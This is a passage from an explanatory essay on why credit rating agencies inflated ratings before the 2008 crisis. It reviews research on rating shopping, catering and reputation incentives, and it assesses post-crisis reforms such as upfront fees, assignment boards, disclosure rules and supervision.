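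Competition can still help if it makes agencies more honest, because two honest agencies are better than one that lies. A second good rating adds less than the first, so competing agencies charge lower fees and gain less from each lie. But they may also have less future business to lose, which weakens the deterrent to lying. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency caught lying loses its second-period profit, these effects cancel exactly. Competing agencies then lie under the same conditions as a single agency, and the single agency is always better.

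The harm depends on many investors being trusting. If everyone understood that a missing rating was probably a bad one, issuers could not profit by hiding it.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds let researchers test these ideas. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Better-quality borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

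Shopping could produce some of this pattern if companies stopped publishing their less favorable ratings. But Griffin and colleagues report that Becker and Milbourn found no support for shopping, which makes catering the more likely explanation.

The result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

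Evidence on whether competition raises ratings is also mixed for government debt. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

### Bonds with only one rating

If issuers hide bad ratings, a single rating on a security should be a warning sign, because another agency may have refused to give the grade the issuer wanted. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, using 30,499 tranches that 534 CDOs held as collateral.

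After accounting for the type of security and when it was issued, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that a tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than a tranche with three, which is consistent with rating shopping. Without those adjustments, the pattern was reversed. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8 percent of the tranches with one rating, 16.2 percent of those with two, and 21.8 percent of those with three, possibly because riskier or more complicated securities needed more ratings to sell.

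The gap was 13.8 points for tranches that started at AAA. It was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the comparison with tranches that had two ratings.

One episode they describe shows how shopping can work without any agency relaxing its standards for a particular client. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which let issuers reach a given rating with less protection than other agencies would probably have required. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P warned that it might change the ratings of 35 tranches from 18 deals. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, thought the missing second ratings probably reflected shopping. S&P may have sincerely believed its assumption, but the assumption still gave issuers a strong reason to choose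 S&P.

### CDOs with two ratings

Griffin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a study of 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. A second rating apparently reassured investors, who demanded about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only Moody's or only S&P had rated. On a typical deal, the lower end of that range was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the fee for another rating.

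The reassurance was misplaced, because CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies had roughly 0.3 to 0.4 times the odds of an event of default, a contractual trigger for problems ranging from a failed coverage test to missed interest. Unlike a downgrade, an event of default does not depend on an agency's opinion. The downgrade results were less consistent. CDOs rated by S&P but not Moody's had fewer S&P downgrades than those rated by both, but Moody's downgrades showed no such difference once the researchers controlled for the yields that investors had demanded.

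The gap came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Among CDOs issued earlier, those with both ratings did about as well as the others, or slightly better. Only 11 percent of the deals lacked one of the two ratings, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Catering explains why a second rating gave investors no extra protection, but not why CDOs with two ratings did worse than those with one. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have pushed their marginal deals to get both ratings, or aimed these deals at less sophisticated investors.

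### How two models produced the same AAA

The more direct evidence of catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the collateral was to default differed by an average of 30 percent, and their default correlations by 57 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through their version of S&P's model, the resulting AAA shares differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 percent by value.

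Agreement between two agencies isn't suspicious by itself, because a bank that wants two AAA ratings can shrink the tranche until it satisfies the stricter agency. But if that were the whole explanation, neither agency would have needed to exceed the AAA share its own model supported, and both often did.

The additions were larger when the rival's model was more lenient. With the riskiness of the deal held constant, S&P typically added about 7 percentage points to its own model's result when Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but a banker who dealt with both could pass on whatever was useful. An honest agency might depart from its model for many reasons, but not because a competitor was more lenient.

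S&P's adjustments also tended to be lower when Moody's was stricter, which catering does not obviously predict, because S&P was then under no pressure to match Moody's. Griffin and colleagues think banks may have designed their deals around Moody's model. Suppose Moody's model allows 79 percent AAA, S&P's allows 85 percent, and the bank sets the tranche at 80 percent. S&P then appears to have subtracted 5 points, when the bank never asked for them. Actual AAA shares were closer to Moody's model, differing from it by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for S&P's. But S&P might also have been using information outside its own model that happened to resemble Moody's analysis.

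Later downgrades make that less likely, as they did in Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency. When S&P's addition was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a deeper S&P downgrade by June 2010 were nearly twice as high. For Moody's, the odds were 32 to 42 percent higher. Where S&P had seen more risk in the collateral than Moody's had, it also tended to downgrade the CDO further than Moody's did. S&P seems to have returned to its own analysis once the deal was sold. Investors probably had not detected the additions, since they received no extra interest on the deals with the largest ones.

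### Can both findings be right?

The two studies point to different mechanisms. If single-rated securities do worse, the missing rating was probably unfavorable, which suggests shopping. If a second rating offers no protection, the second agency probably did not judge independently, which suggests catering.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies examined different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the bonds inside CDOs, most of them backed by home loans, while Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves. Only 35 of the 1,836 single-rated tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample came from CDOs, so we can learn almost nothing about the CDO market from their result. Their data also stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues repeated their tests on CDOs built from asset-backed securities and got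 the same results, so the types of CDO in their sample do not explain the difference between the two findings.

The same commercial pressure could produce both patterns. Suppose a bank threatens to take a deal elsewhere unless an agency rates it AAA. If the agency refuses, the bank sells the security with only another agency's rating, and a researcher later finds a weak single-rated bond. If the agency gives in, the security has two AAA ratings, and the second means very little. Benmelech and Dlugosz noted that the threat to use only one agency could push both toward lenient standards. Gary Witt, the former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that banks did make such threats.

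For CDOs, catering is the better-supported explanation. About 85 percent of the AAA debt by value carried ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so issuers could rarely have hidden either agency's rating. Shopping probably mattered more for the mortgage bonds inside the CDOs, but single-rated tranches made up only about 6 percent of the Benmelech and Dlugosz sample. An issuer with two good ratings could also have withheld an unfavorable third, and neither study had data on unpublished ratings.

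## Why the agencies' reputations did not keep them honest

Rating agencies typically answered worries about who paid them by saying that an agency that sold inflated grades would lose the credibility that made its grades worth buying. *The Economist* argued in 1996 that if investors stopped believing an agency, its ratings would no longer affect borrowers' cost of capital and borrowers would stop paying for them, so "market forces should make rating agencies careful of their good names" (quoted in Mariano 2008, *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*). Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, called this the dominant view among legal scholars and policymakers.

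The argument needs five things to be true:

1. Investors discover that ratings were wrong.
2. They trace the errors to the agency and not to bad luck.
3. Clients then take their business elsewhere.
4. The income the agency loses is worth more than the profit it made by being lenient.
5. The people who make decisions inside the agency bear enough of that loss to care.

Each was at least partly false in the mortgage boom. The weakest was probably the assumption that clients would leave.

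### When honesty pays

An agency that cares only about profit will stay honest as long as

s < q × δ × V

Here s is the extra profit it can make now by being lenient, and q is the chance that investors expose it. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today. V is the value, next year, of all the future profit that exposure would destroy. (The condition in the Bolton model has the same form, but q there was only the accuracy of the agency's signal. Here it is the whole chance of getting caught.)

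Suppose, for illustration, that a good reputation brings in a profit of 10 every year and δ is 0.9. V is then 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If leniency would earn an extra 10 this year and the chance of exposure is 0.2, the agency gains 10 but expects to lose 18 (0.2 × 0.9 × 100), so it earns more by staying honest. In a boom, there are more deals to win and fewer bad loans default, so the gain from leniency rises and the chance of exposure falls.

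| | Gain from leniency (s) | Chance of exposure (q) | Expected loss (q × δ × V) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 0.2 | 18 | Yes |
| More profit from leniency | 20 | 0.2 | 18 | No |
| Less chance of exposure | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | No |
| Boom, with both changes | 20 | 0.1 | 9 | No |

Either change is enough on its own. With both, V would have to be above 222 before honesty paid again.

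V also includes only the profit that the agency would lose if it were exposed. If four-fifths of its business would stay whatever investors thought of it, V is 20 instead of 100. The expected loss in an ordinary year is then only 3.6, and the agency does better by being lenient even without a boom.

### Why booms make it worse

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, built a model in which nobody lies and the agency decides only how much to spend on analysts. Analysts always recognize a good investment but sometimes pass a bad one, and more expensive analysts do so less often. The agency earns a fee only when it gives a good rating. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors abandon the agency permanently.

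In this model, catching one more bad investment costs the agency a fee today. In return, the agency avoids a probability p, the chance that a bad investment defaults, of losing its future business. Spending on better analysts can therefore pay only if

fee < p × δ × V

This is the same condition as before, where the fee is the gain from leniency and p is the chance of exposure. It applies to neglect as much as to deliberate inflation, so it covers cases like the Moody's manager who would not pay for a better analyst.

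In a boom, fees rise, a larger share of investments is good, the bad ones default less often, and good analysts become more expensive. All four changes reduce what a rating agency spends on accuracy. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006. Banks such as Goldman Sachs offered million-dollar pay packages to analysts who had earned much less at the agencies, according to a *New York Times* report that Bar-Isaac and Shapiro quote. In October 2006 an S&P employee complained in an email of a "severe understaffing situation" that did not show in the firm's revenues.

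The model's result depends on the boom being temporary. If fees rose permanently, the agency would gain more from leniency but also have more future income to protect, so it could become either more or less lenient. A boom that will soon end raises only the immediate gain, so the agency has reason to "milk" its reputation while business is good and rebuild it in the next recession, when analysts are cheaper. The longer the agency expects the boom to last, the more it spends on accuracy.

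This makes it hard to say what the model predicts for analysts who sincerely thought house prices would keep rising. They would have expected many more profitable years, which gave them a reason to protect the firm's reputation. But they would also have expected few defaults, and therefore little chance that anyone would discover a careless rating.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite as support the decline in mortgage rating standards from 2005 to mid-2007 and the growth of upward adjustments to CDO ratings. Corporate ratings fit less well. Companies were also doing well for most of those years, yet the agencies made corporate ratings stricter, so a boom alone evidently did not make them lenient about everything.

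### Complex products and trusted agencies

One difference between the two markets was how much the agencies earned from complex products. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a model to show that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from other sources. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will inflate ratings, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to do so.

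*Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), explains why the most trusted agency in the model can be the least honest. Investors do not know whether an agency is committed to telling the truth or tells it only when that is profitable. The more they believe it is committed, the more it can charge for a high rating. An agency that is only pretending therefore earns the most from an inflated rating when investors trust it most. It also has little to gain from another year of honesty, because investors already believe nearly everything it tells them. Mathis and colleagues also describe cycles in which an agency builds up its reputation, uses it up by inflating ratings, and then rebuilds it.

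Income from simpler products helps keep an agency honest because dishonest ratings put that income at risk too. Suppose ordinary corporate ratings add 300 to V in the boom example, bringing it to 400. The expected loss rises from 9 to 36, which is more than the gain of 20, so the agency stays honest. Even at the peak of the mortgage market, more than half of Moody's revenue came from elsewhere. The model gives no threshold for judging whether that was enough.

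As evidence for their theory, Mathis and colleagues reported that the AAA share of subprime mortgage securities had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal. This is not very strong evidence, because the agencies might have grown more optimistic for honest reasons. Before any adjustment for risk, the protection beneath subprime ratings had not shrunk.

More seriously, the agencies' corporate ratings business may not have been at risk at all. Hunt argued that an agency has no reputation for rating a product it has never rated before, and so has nothing to lose by rating it badly. Investors can know that some ratings of new products are poor and still sensibly rely on them, as long as the ratings are good enough on average. Even if a failure hurt the reputation of the agency's other ratings, a large enough new market would be worth the damage.

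Hunt's argument fits CDOs built from subprime bonds better than it fits ordinary mortgage bonds. Banks had been selling mortgage bonds in tranches since the 1980s. Subprime securities became important only in the 2000s, and CDOs made from them were newer still. The ratings on these CDOs also failed worst. But new products are harder to rate accurately, even for an honest agency, so the pattern does not show that having no reputation to protect made the agencies careless.

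### Finding the errors and placing the blame

Investors can punish an agency only if they can tell that a rating was bad. In *Believe Only What You See*, Elamin compared two models of an agency that deals with investors repeatedly. If investors can never verify a rating, the agency never reveals what it knows. If they have any chance of verifying it, however small, the agency can be honest in equilibrium if it is patient enough. Elamin uses this difference to explain why the agencies rated ordinary bonds well and pooled securities badly.

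In the earlier illustration, patience can make up for a small chance of exposure. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a yearly profit of 10 is worth 1,000, and the expected loss in the boom rises from 9 to 99. An agency that patient would stay honest even if its chance of getting caught were only 1 in 40. But few companies value distant profits that highly, and AAA ratings are especially hard to check because the standard allows so few defaults.

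The failure of the mortgage securities was obvious, but blame was harder to assign because the fall in house prices was a partly valid excuse and all three agencies had made similar mistakes. An investor who lost faith in Moody's in 2008 had no particular reason to trust S&P or Fitch more, so the failure gave clients little reason to switch agencies.

Concern for reputation can even make ratings less accurate. In Mariano's model, the agency has no conflict of interest, but it is unsure how good its own analysis is and wants to look competent. When the public is already confident that a project will succeed, an agency with evidence to the contrary may ignore that evidence and give a good rating, for fear of being the one that got it wrong. When the public expects failure, the agency may likewise ignore favorable evidence and give a bad rating.

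In less clear-cut cases, an agency's behavior depends on whether it has a competitor. A project with a bad rating gets no funding, so nobody finds out whether the rating was right. An agency with no competitor can therefore hide its weaknesses by giving too many bad ratings. When two agencies compete, each needs to prove itself to win the next client, and only a good rating gives it the chance to do so. The two agencies therefore sometimes give good ratings to projects that both the public and their own analysts expect to fail.

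Mariano's model, published in May 2008, describes a plausible way for analysts to go wrong in a housing boom, although it does not refer specifically to mortgages. An agency that had cut its ratings in 2005 would have looked foolish for at least a year, whereas one that shared the general optimism could later point out that everyone else had been wrong too.

### Did the agencies sell information or a regulatory license?

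In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that issuers pay rating agencies for a regulatory license rather than for their reputation. Regulators treat highly rated bonds more favorably, so a good grade is valuable to the issuer whether or not it is accurate. An agency can keep selling such grades for as long as regulators recognize it, so losing credibility would cost it very little, just as V shrinks when most clients would stay regardless.

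Some of the best evidence for this view comes from DBRS, a smaller agency that the SEC recognized in 2003. Jeon and Lovo describe how Kisgen and Strahan compared the effect of DBRS ratings on bond yields before and after that decision. Yields followed the ratings more closely after recognition, even though recognition did not make the agency's analysts any better. The change was greatest around the boundary between investment grade and junk, where the most important rules apply. So issuers were paying at least partly for regulatory treatment.

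White, who blamed regulation for the agencies' central role, proposed in Senate testimony that regulators stop relying on ratings and let the bond market decide whom to trust. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, also fault regulation, arguing that regulators' reliance on ratings distorts them more than who pays for them does. In their model, an agency's reputation does ensure sound ratings.

Partnoy's view is open to several objections. Investors paid for ratings for more than twenty years before the first federal rule mentioned them, so the information in them must once have been worth buying. Private parties also use ratings voluntarily in investment guidelines and collateral agreements, and Jeon and Lovo expect this demand to survive even if regulators stop using ratings.

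If issuers wanted only a license, they should have been happy to buy it from any recognized agency. The SEC recognized seven more agencies between 2003 and 2008, but Jeon and Lovo report that this had little substantial effect on the big three's dominance. Investors apparently cared which agency issued a rating. That does not prove the big three were more accurate, since many investment guidelines were written around the best-known agencies.

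The license view also predicts a race to the bottom, because agencies selling nearly identical licenses can compete only by being cheaper or more lenient. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate ratings became higher and less informative as Fitch grew, which supports this prediction, although other researchers dispute the finding. Doherty and colleagues found the opposite in insurance. When S&P began rating insurers, which previously only A.M. Best had rated, it used stricter standards than A.M. Best did.

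Jeon and Lovo conclude that both views are partly right. The license is a good explanation of how the agencies kept their business after 2008, but a weaker explanation of why mortgage ratings in particular were so bad, because the agencies sold the same license to companies and were making their corporate ratings stricter in those years.

### Would better rivals have won the business?

Even without any regulation, clients might not have left. Jeon and Lovo separately model an established agency that faces a series of newcomers who may be more capable but have not yet proved it. They find that the established agency can dominate the market without a threat from competitors even if it is "rather incompetent", provided that investors believe it is at least sincere and that no agency can charge more for a low rating than for a high one.

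Competition can also weaken the incentive to be honest. *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (Lo, 2012) finds that competition lowers the value of a good reputation but not the short-term gain from lying. The finding about short-term gain depends on the model. In Bolton and colleagues' model, competing agencies charge lower fees, so they gain less from each lie.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found that two agencies might be either more or less accurate than one, depending on the circumstances. Each hopes that the other will make a mistake and leave it with the whole market. If one agency starts spending more on accuracy, the other has less chance of gaining the whole market and responds by spending less. In either case, their ratings are usually worse in booms than in recessions.

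### What the prices of mortgage bonds show

Issuers would have gained little from inflated ratings if investors had seen through them. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) tested how closely investors followed the agencies by comparing the prices of subprime mortgage bonds issued before the crisis. They found that prices rose and fell with the rating, even after controlling for many characteristics of each bond and its loans.

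That would have been reasonable if the ratings contained extra information about risk. But the part of the rating that the other characteristics could not explain predicted defaults much less well than it predicted prices. The researchers concluded that prices had been too sensitive to ratings, although they called their evidence preliminary.

Investors may have trusted the agencies too much, or they may have paid extra for the favorable regulatory treatment that came with a high grade. We cannot tell which from prices alone. In either case, a higher grade could raise the price of an issuer's bonds even if it predicted little, so issuers had good reason to seek one.

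The extra interest that investors demanded from the biggest issuers in boom years was evidently not enough to make inflation unprofitable.

### A reputation for leniency

An agency also has a reputation among the issuers who hire it. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, modeled an agency that wants a reputation for credibility among investors and a private reputation for leniency among issuers. In a market with only a few issuers, an agency may inflate ratings to build both reputations at once. Frenkel suggests that this is why rating inflation occurred in mortgage securities in particular.

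The number of issuers matters because a bank that brings dozens of deals can remember a favor and return it. A company that sells one bond every few years has less to offer. If leniency also wins future business, the agency has more to gain from it, and honesty pays only if

s + δ × B < q × δ × V

where B is the value, next year, of the extra business. In the ordinary year of the illustration, a B of only 10 raises the gain from 10 to 19. That is just above the expected loss of 18, and leniency now pays.

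An unusual episode after the crisis let researchers see which reputation S&P tried to repair after it lost business. It began in the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities, which pool loans on properties such as offices, hotels and shopping malls. About a third of that market consists of "fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones.

In December 2010 S&P changed a calculation behind its fusion ratings in a way that tended to reduce the protection a deal needed. But the reports it published for investors still showed figures from the old method. In July 2011, after investors asked about the method, S&P announced a review and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The withdrawal held up the deal for weeks and angered issuers and investors. For more than a year afterward, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion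 deal.

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, studied what S&P did next. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion, and some people in the market considered them lenient. JP Morgan hired S&P within weeks, but took the unusual step of hiring three other agencies for the same deal. Some investors saw this as an attempt to calm concerns about S&P.

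The researchers compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches, so differences in bond quality could not explain any gap between them. From 2008 until July 2011, S&P never disagreed with the other two on a fusion tranche. Afterward, its ratings were about 0.1 notches higher than theirs on average. Most tranches at the top of a deal get AAA from every agency, and without those the gap was about 0.2 notches.

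| Fusion deals after July 2011 | How much higher S&P's ratings were, in notches |
|---|---|
| All tranches | 0.09 |
| Without tranches that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 |
| Issuers with above-median market share | 0.14 |
| Issuers with below-median market share | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

S&P's extra generosity went to the issuers with the most business to give, as Frenkel's model would predict. In other kinds of commercial mortgage deals, where S&P had not been shut out, its ratings did not change relative to those of other agencies. Its share of fusion deals partly recovered. Relative to the change in its rivals' shares, S&P's share was about 70 percentage points below its earlier level during the shutout and about 43 points below it afterward.

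Baghai and Becker are cautious about what caused the recovery, because S&P might also have changed its prices or other terms. They also could not check whether S&P's ratings were too high, because none of the deals from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted when they wrote. Moody's and Fitch may instead have been too strict. S&P also rated only 32 fusion deals in the sample. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), keeps the main findings.

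The episode partly supports the reputation argument, since S&P's clients left at once and stayed away for a year. But they left after a procedural mistake disrupted a deal, and S&P regained some of their business while giving higher ratings than its competitors. In 2012, Reuters quoted one investor who already suspected that S&P was trying to "buy market share", but issuers still hired it.

However, a gap of a tenth of a notch is small, and Baghai and Becker note that commercial pressure may have only a modest effect. Chu and Rysman (2019) give another reason for some optimism, finding that agencies distorted commercial mortgage ratings in favor of issuers before the crisis but did so less afterward.

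### What the failures cost the agencies

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, seeking about $5 billion. In February 2015 S&P settled with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million. Neither settlement included a finding that the firm had broken the law.

S&P also paid about $58 million to the SEC in 2015 over its conduct in commercial mortgage ratings, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The SEC barred it from rating fusion deals for a year. Other settlements were much larger, but unlike the ban, they did not take away business in the market where the misconduct had occurred.

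Moody's made a net profit of $701 million in 2007, so its settlement equaled about fifteen months of profit at that rate. But the payment was more than ten years away for an executive deciding on a rating in 2006. Even if the executive had been certain of it, a discount factor of 0.9 a year would have reduced its value to about $300 million.

The loss of business was also temporary. The table gives figures from Moody's annual reports.

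| Year | Moody's revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $2.26 billion | $0.70 billion |
| 2008 | $1.75 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 2011 | $2.28 billion | $0.57 billion |
| 2024 | $7.09 billion | $2.06 billion |

Much of Moody's later growth came from selling data and software, but its ratings business alone brought in about $3.8 billion in 2024, compared with $1.78 billion in 2007. US consumer prices rose by about half over that period, so ratings revenue grew roughly 40 percent in real terms. S&P's ratings division had revenue of about $4.4 billion in 2024.

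In 2008, the three big agencies had issued 98 percent of the outstanding ratings from recognized agencies, according to SEC figures that Hunt cites. In the early 2020s, they still had about 95 percent. Smaller agencies have made more progress in pooled securities, and by the mid-2010s seven or eight agencies were competing to rate commercial mortgage deals.

After the failures, investors almost completely stopped buying new subprime securities, and the agencies lost the fees from rating them. But the failures hurt the agencies less than they hurt the market for those securities. Companies and governments still needed ratings for their ordinary bonds and kept buying them from the same three agencies.

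### Who inside the firm bore the loss

Even a penalty big enough to deter a firm may not deter the people who run it. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, a law review article on the agencies, opens with a message in which someone inside the industry hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

Suppose exposure would take three years, and V would be worth 100 at that point. With an annual discount factor of 0.9 and a 20 percent chance of exposure, the firm expects to lose 14.6 in today's terms, so it would turn down a gain of 10. Now suppose a manager makes the decision. The manager's pay rises and falls with the firm's profit, and the manager has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year. The manager's effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which reduces the expected loss to 7.5, so the manager would accept the gain of 10.

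Analysts who hoped to move to one of the banks whose deals they rated had even less reason to protect the firm's reputation. Senior managers with large shareholdings had more reason to, because Moody's share price fell steeply in 2007 and 2008. But the shares later recovered, and the shareholders who paid for the 2017 settlement were not necessarily the ones who had profited from the boom. Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive of Moody's in 2005, kept the job until the end of 2020.

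## Changing who pays, who chooses and who sees the rating

After 2008, lawmakers and economists proposed many ways to make ratings more honest. Some would change when the issuer pays or who picks the agency. Others would disclose more to investors, make regulators rely less on ratings, or expose the agencies to lawsuits. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2010) noted that Europe and the United States had both taken major steps to hold the agencies accountable, and asked whether those steps dealt with the causes of the mortgage failures. Few of the proposals that would have most reduced issuers' influence over the agencies took effect.

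### Paying before the verdict

Agencies usually earned their fee on a mortgage deal only if the bank used the rating. In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got Moody's, S&P and Fitch to agree to charge for their initial review of an RMBS whether or not the bank then hired them. They also agreed to disclose which deals they had reviewed, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not hired it.

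In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency lies only to win the fee, so it has no immediate gain from lying if it is paid regardless of the rating it gives. They recommended combining upfront fees with a duty to publish every rating, since an issuer could otherwise still pay several agencies and use the best result.

Even then, an upfront fee protects only the agency's income from the current deal, and the bank can take its next one to a more lenient agency. In the earlier illustration, an agency that inflated ratings during a boom expected to lose 9 from the risk of being found out. If leniency wins it extra business from the bank worth 20 next year, or 18 in today's terms, the agency still does better by being lenient.

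The agreement never had a real test because banks issued almost no new mortgage securities without government backing for several years after 2008. It also did not cover CDOs, whose ratings had failed worst.

### Letting someone else choose the agency

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more ambitious plan by Senator Al Franken. A board supervised by the SEC and made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency to give each pooled security its first rating. The board could have chosen by lottery or considered each agency's record. The issuer would still have paid, and could have hired more agencies itself. Mathis and colleagues had proposed a similar system, called platform-pays, in which the issuer pays a central platform, such as an exchange, and the platform chooses the agency.

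Under either system, an agency gets no extra work for pleasing an issuer. But an agency that receives its share of deals by lottery has little reason to rate them accurately. A board that rewards accuracy avoids this problem if it can measure accuracy. It probably could for low grades, because enough of those bonds default within a few years to compare the agencies. For the top grade, it would be close to impossible in normal times, because so few of those bonds should default. Some opponents also worried that investors would treat assigned ratings as government-approved.

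Congress left Franken's board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, and told the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it has never set up an assignment system.

### Showing investors more

Disclosure leaves the issuer in charge of hiring but makes it harder to hide the result. In the earlier example of two honest agencies that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, 27 percent of the securities with a good rating are bad if issuers publish only the better of their two ratings. If investors can see both, they can distinguish the securities that passed twice, of which about 6 percent are bad, from those on which the agencies disagreed, of which half are bad.

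European rules require agencies to disclose every pooled security that an issuer submits for an initial review, even if the issuer then hires another agency. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but never adopted the rule.

Since 2010, the SEC has required a bank that hires an agency to rate a pooled security to give the same data to any other recognized agency that asks for it and meets certain conditions. The SEC hoped that a rival would publish an unsolicited rating if the hired agency's rating was too generous. Agencies have seldom done so, because nobody pays them for the work.

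Investors can also use better data to check a rating themselves. Since late 2016, issuers of publicly registered mortgage securities have had to publish details of each loan. But most mortgage deals that lack government backing are now private offerings, which are exempt. Disclosure also does little to prevent catering.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

If issuers pay for a regulatory license, as Partnoy argued, regulators could make inflated ratings less valuable if they stopped using ratings. But then nobody might pay for the information. Veldkamp and Kurlat (2016) modeled what happens when a government stops requiring ratings. If an asset has many potential investors, most of them buy ratings for themselves. If it has few, the issuer provides one. With a number in between, the market doesn't supply full information and the asset's price falls. Even then, neither issuers nor investors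 in the model would want the requirement back.

Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Bank regulators replaced them with other measures of risk. For pooled securities, for example, banks can use a formula that takes account of a tranche's place in the order of losses and how many of the underlying loans are late. The SEC removed ratings from its rules for broker-dealers and money market funds. Regulators in other countries still use ratings to set capital requirements for banks. US insurance regulators still use them for insurers because these regulators are state agencies, and the order covered only federal ones.

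In 2009, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their rules, stopped using ratings to set the capital that insurers held against RMBS. It instead hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on each bond, and later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. The regulator therefore chose the certifier, and the issuer had no say in the choice.

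*Replacing Ratings* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found that by 2012 insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities, whereas the old system would have required about $19.4 billion. The new estimates were not obviously bad measures of risk. Much of the saving came from the rules, which gave insurers credit for losses they had already recognized in their accounts and left little margin for losses beyond the expected ones. Later work by Becker and others found that insurers were more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities under the new rules, especially if they were short of capital. So replacing a conflicted certifier removed one source of leniency, but the regulator could still be lenient in how it used the new certifier's numbers.

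In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) concluded that the Dodd-Frank reforms had failed and blamed regulators for much of the failure. His criticism of regulators fits the assignment system and the liability rules better than the bank capital rules, where regulators did what Congress had asked.

### Lawsuits and supervision

The threat of lawsuits makes inflating ratings more expensive for an agency, whether or not its reputation suffers. But courts, like investors, have trouble telling inflation from bad luck, so an agency that fears paying for honest mistakes may rate everything lower or refuse to rate at all.

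Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating. It also repealed a rule that had protected recognized agencies from the liability that accountants face when an issuer quotes their work in a registered prospectus. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. This stopped issuers from selling many asset-backed securities to the public, because another SEC rule required ratings in the prospectuses. Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help, and SEC staff agreed within days not to enforce the requirement, then extended that promise indefinitely in November. The agencies avoided the new liability by withholding their consent, which they could do only because the market could not function without them.

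The act may still have made agencies more cautious in rating companies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang reported in 2015 that corporate ratings became lower after Dodd-Frank, with more false warnings of default. Downgrades also moved prices less, which suggests that investors learned less from them. Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate, and general caution after the crisis could have had a similar effect.

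Europe relied more on supervision. Since 2011, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has registered and inspected agencies throughout the European Union. It fined Fitch's European companies about €5 million in 2019 and Moody's about €3.7 million in 2021 over conflicts of interest involving shareholders, the kind Kedia and colleagues had studied. The Moody's fine was less than the firm's average daily profit in 2024. ESMA can also order agencies to make changes, so its influence is greater than the fines suggest, but it is not allowed to interfere with the content of a rating.

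In 2011 the European Commission also proposed making issuers change agencies every few years. Rotation should weaken the long relationships that Mählmann linked to inflated ratings, and give the next agency a chance to expose its predecessor's mistakes. But it could also replace an agency that knows the issuer well with one that has to start again. The law that the EU adopted in 2013 applied rotation only to securities backed by other pooled securities, such as CDOs made of mortgage bonds. An agency can rate such deals from the same bank for four years and must then stop rating them for up to four more. Hardly anyone was issuing these securities by 2013, so the rule provides almost no evidence on whether rotation works.

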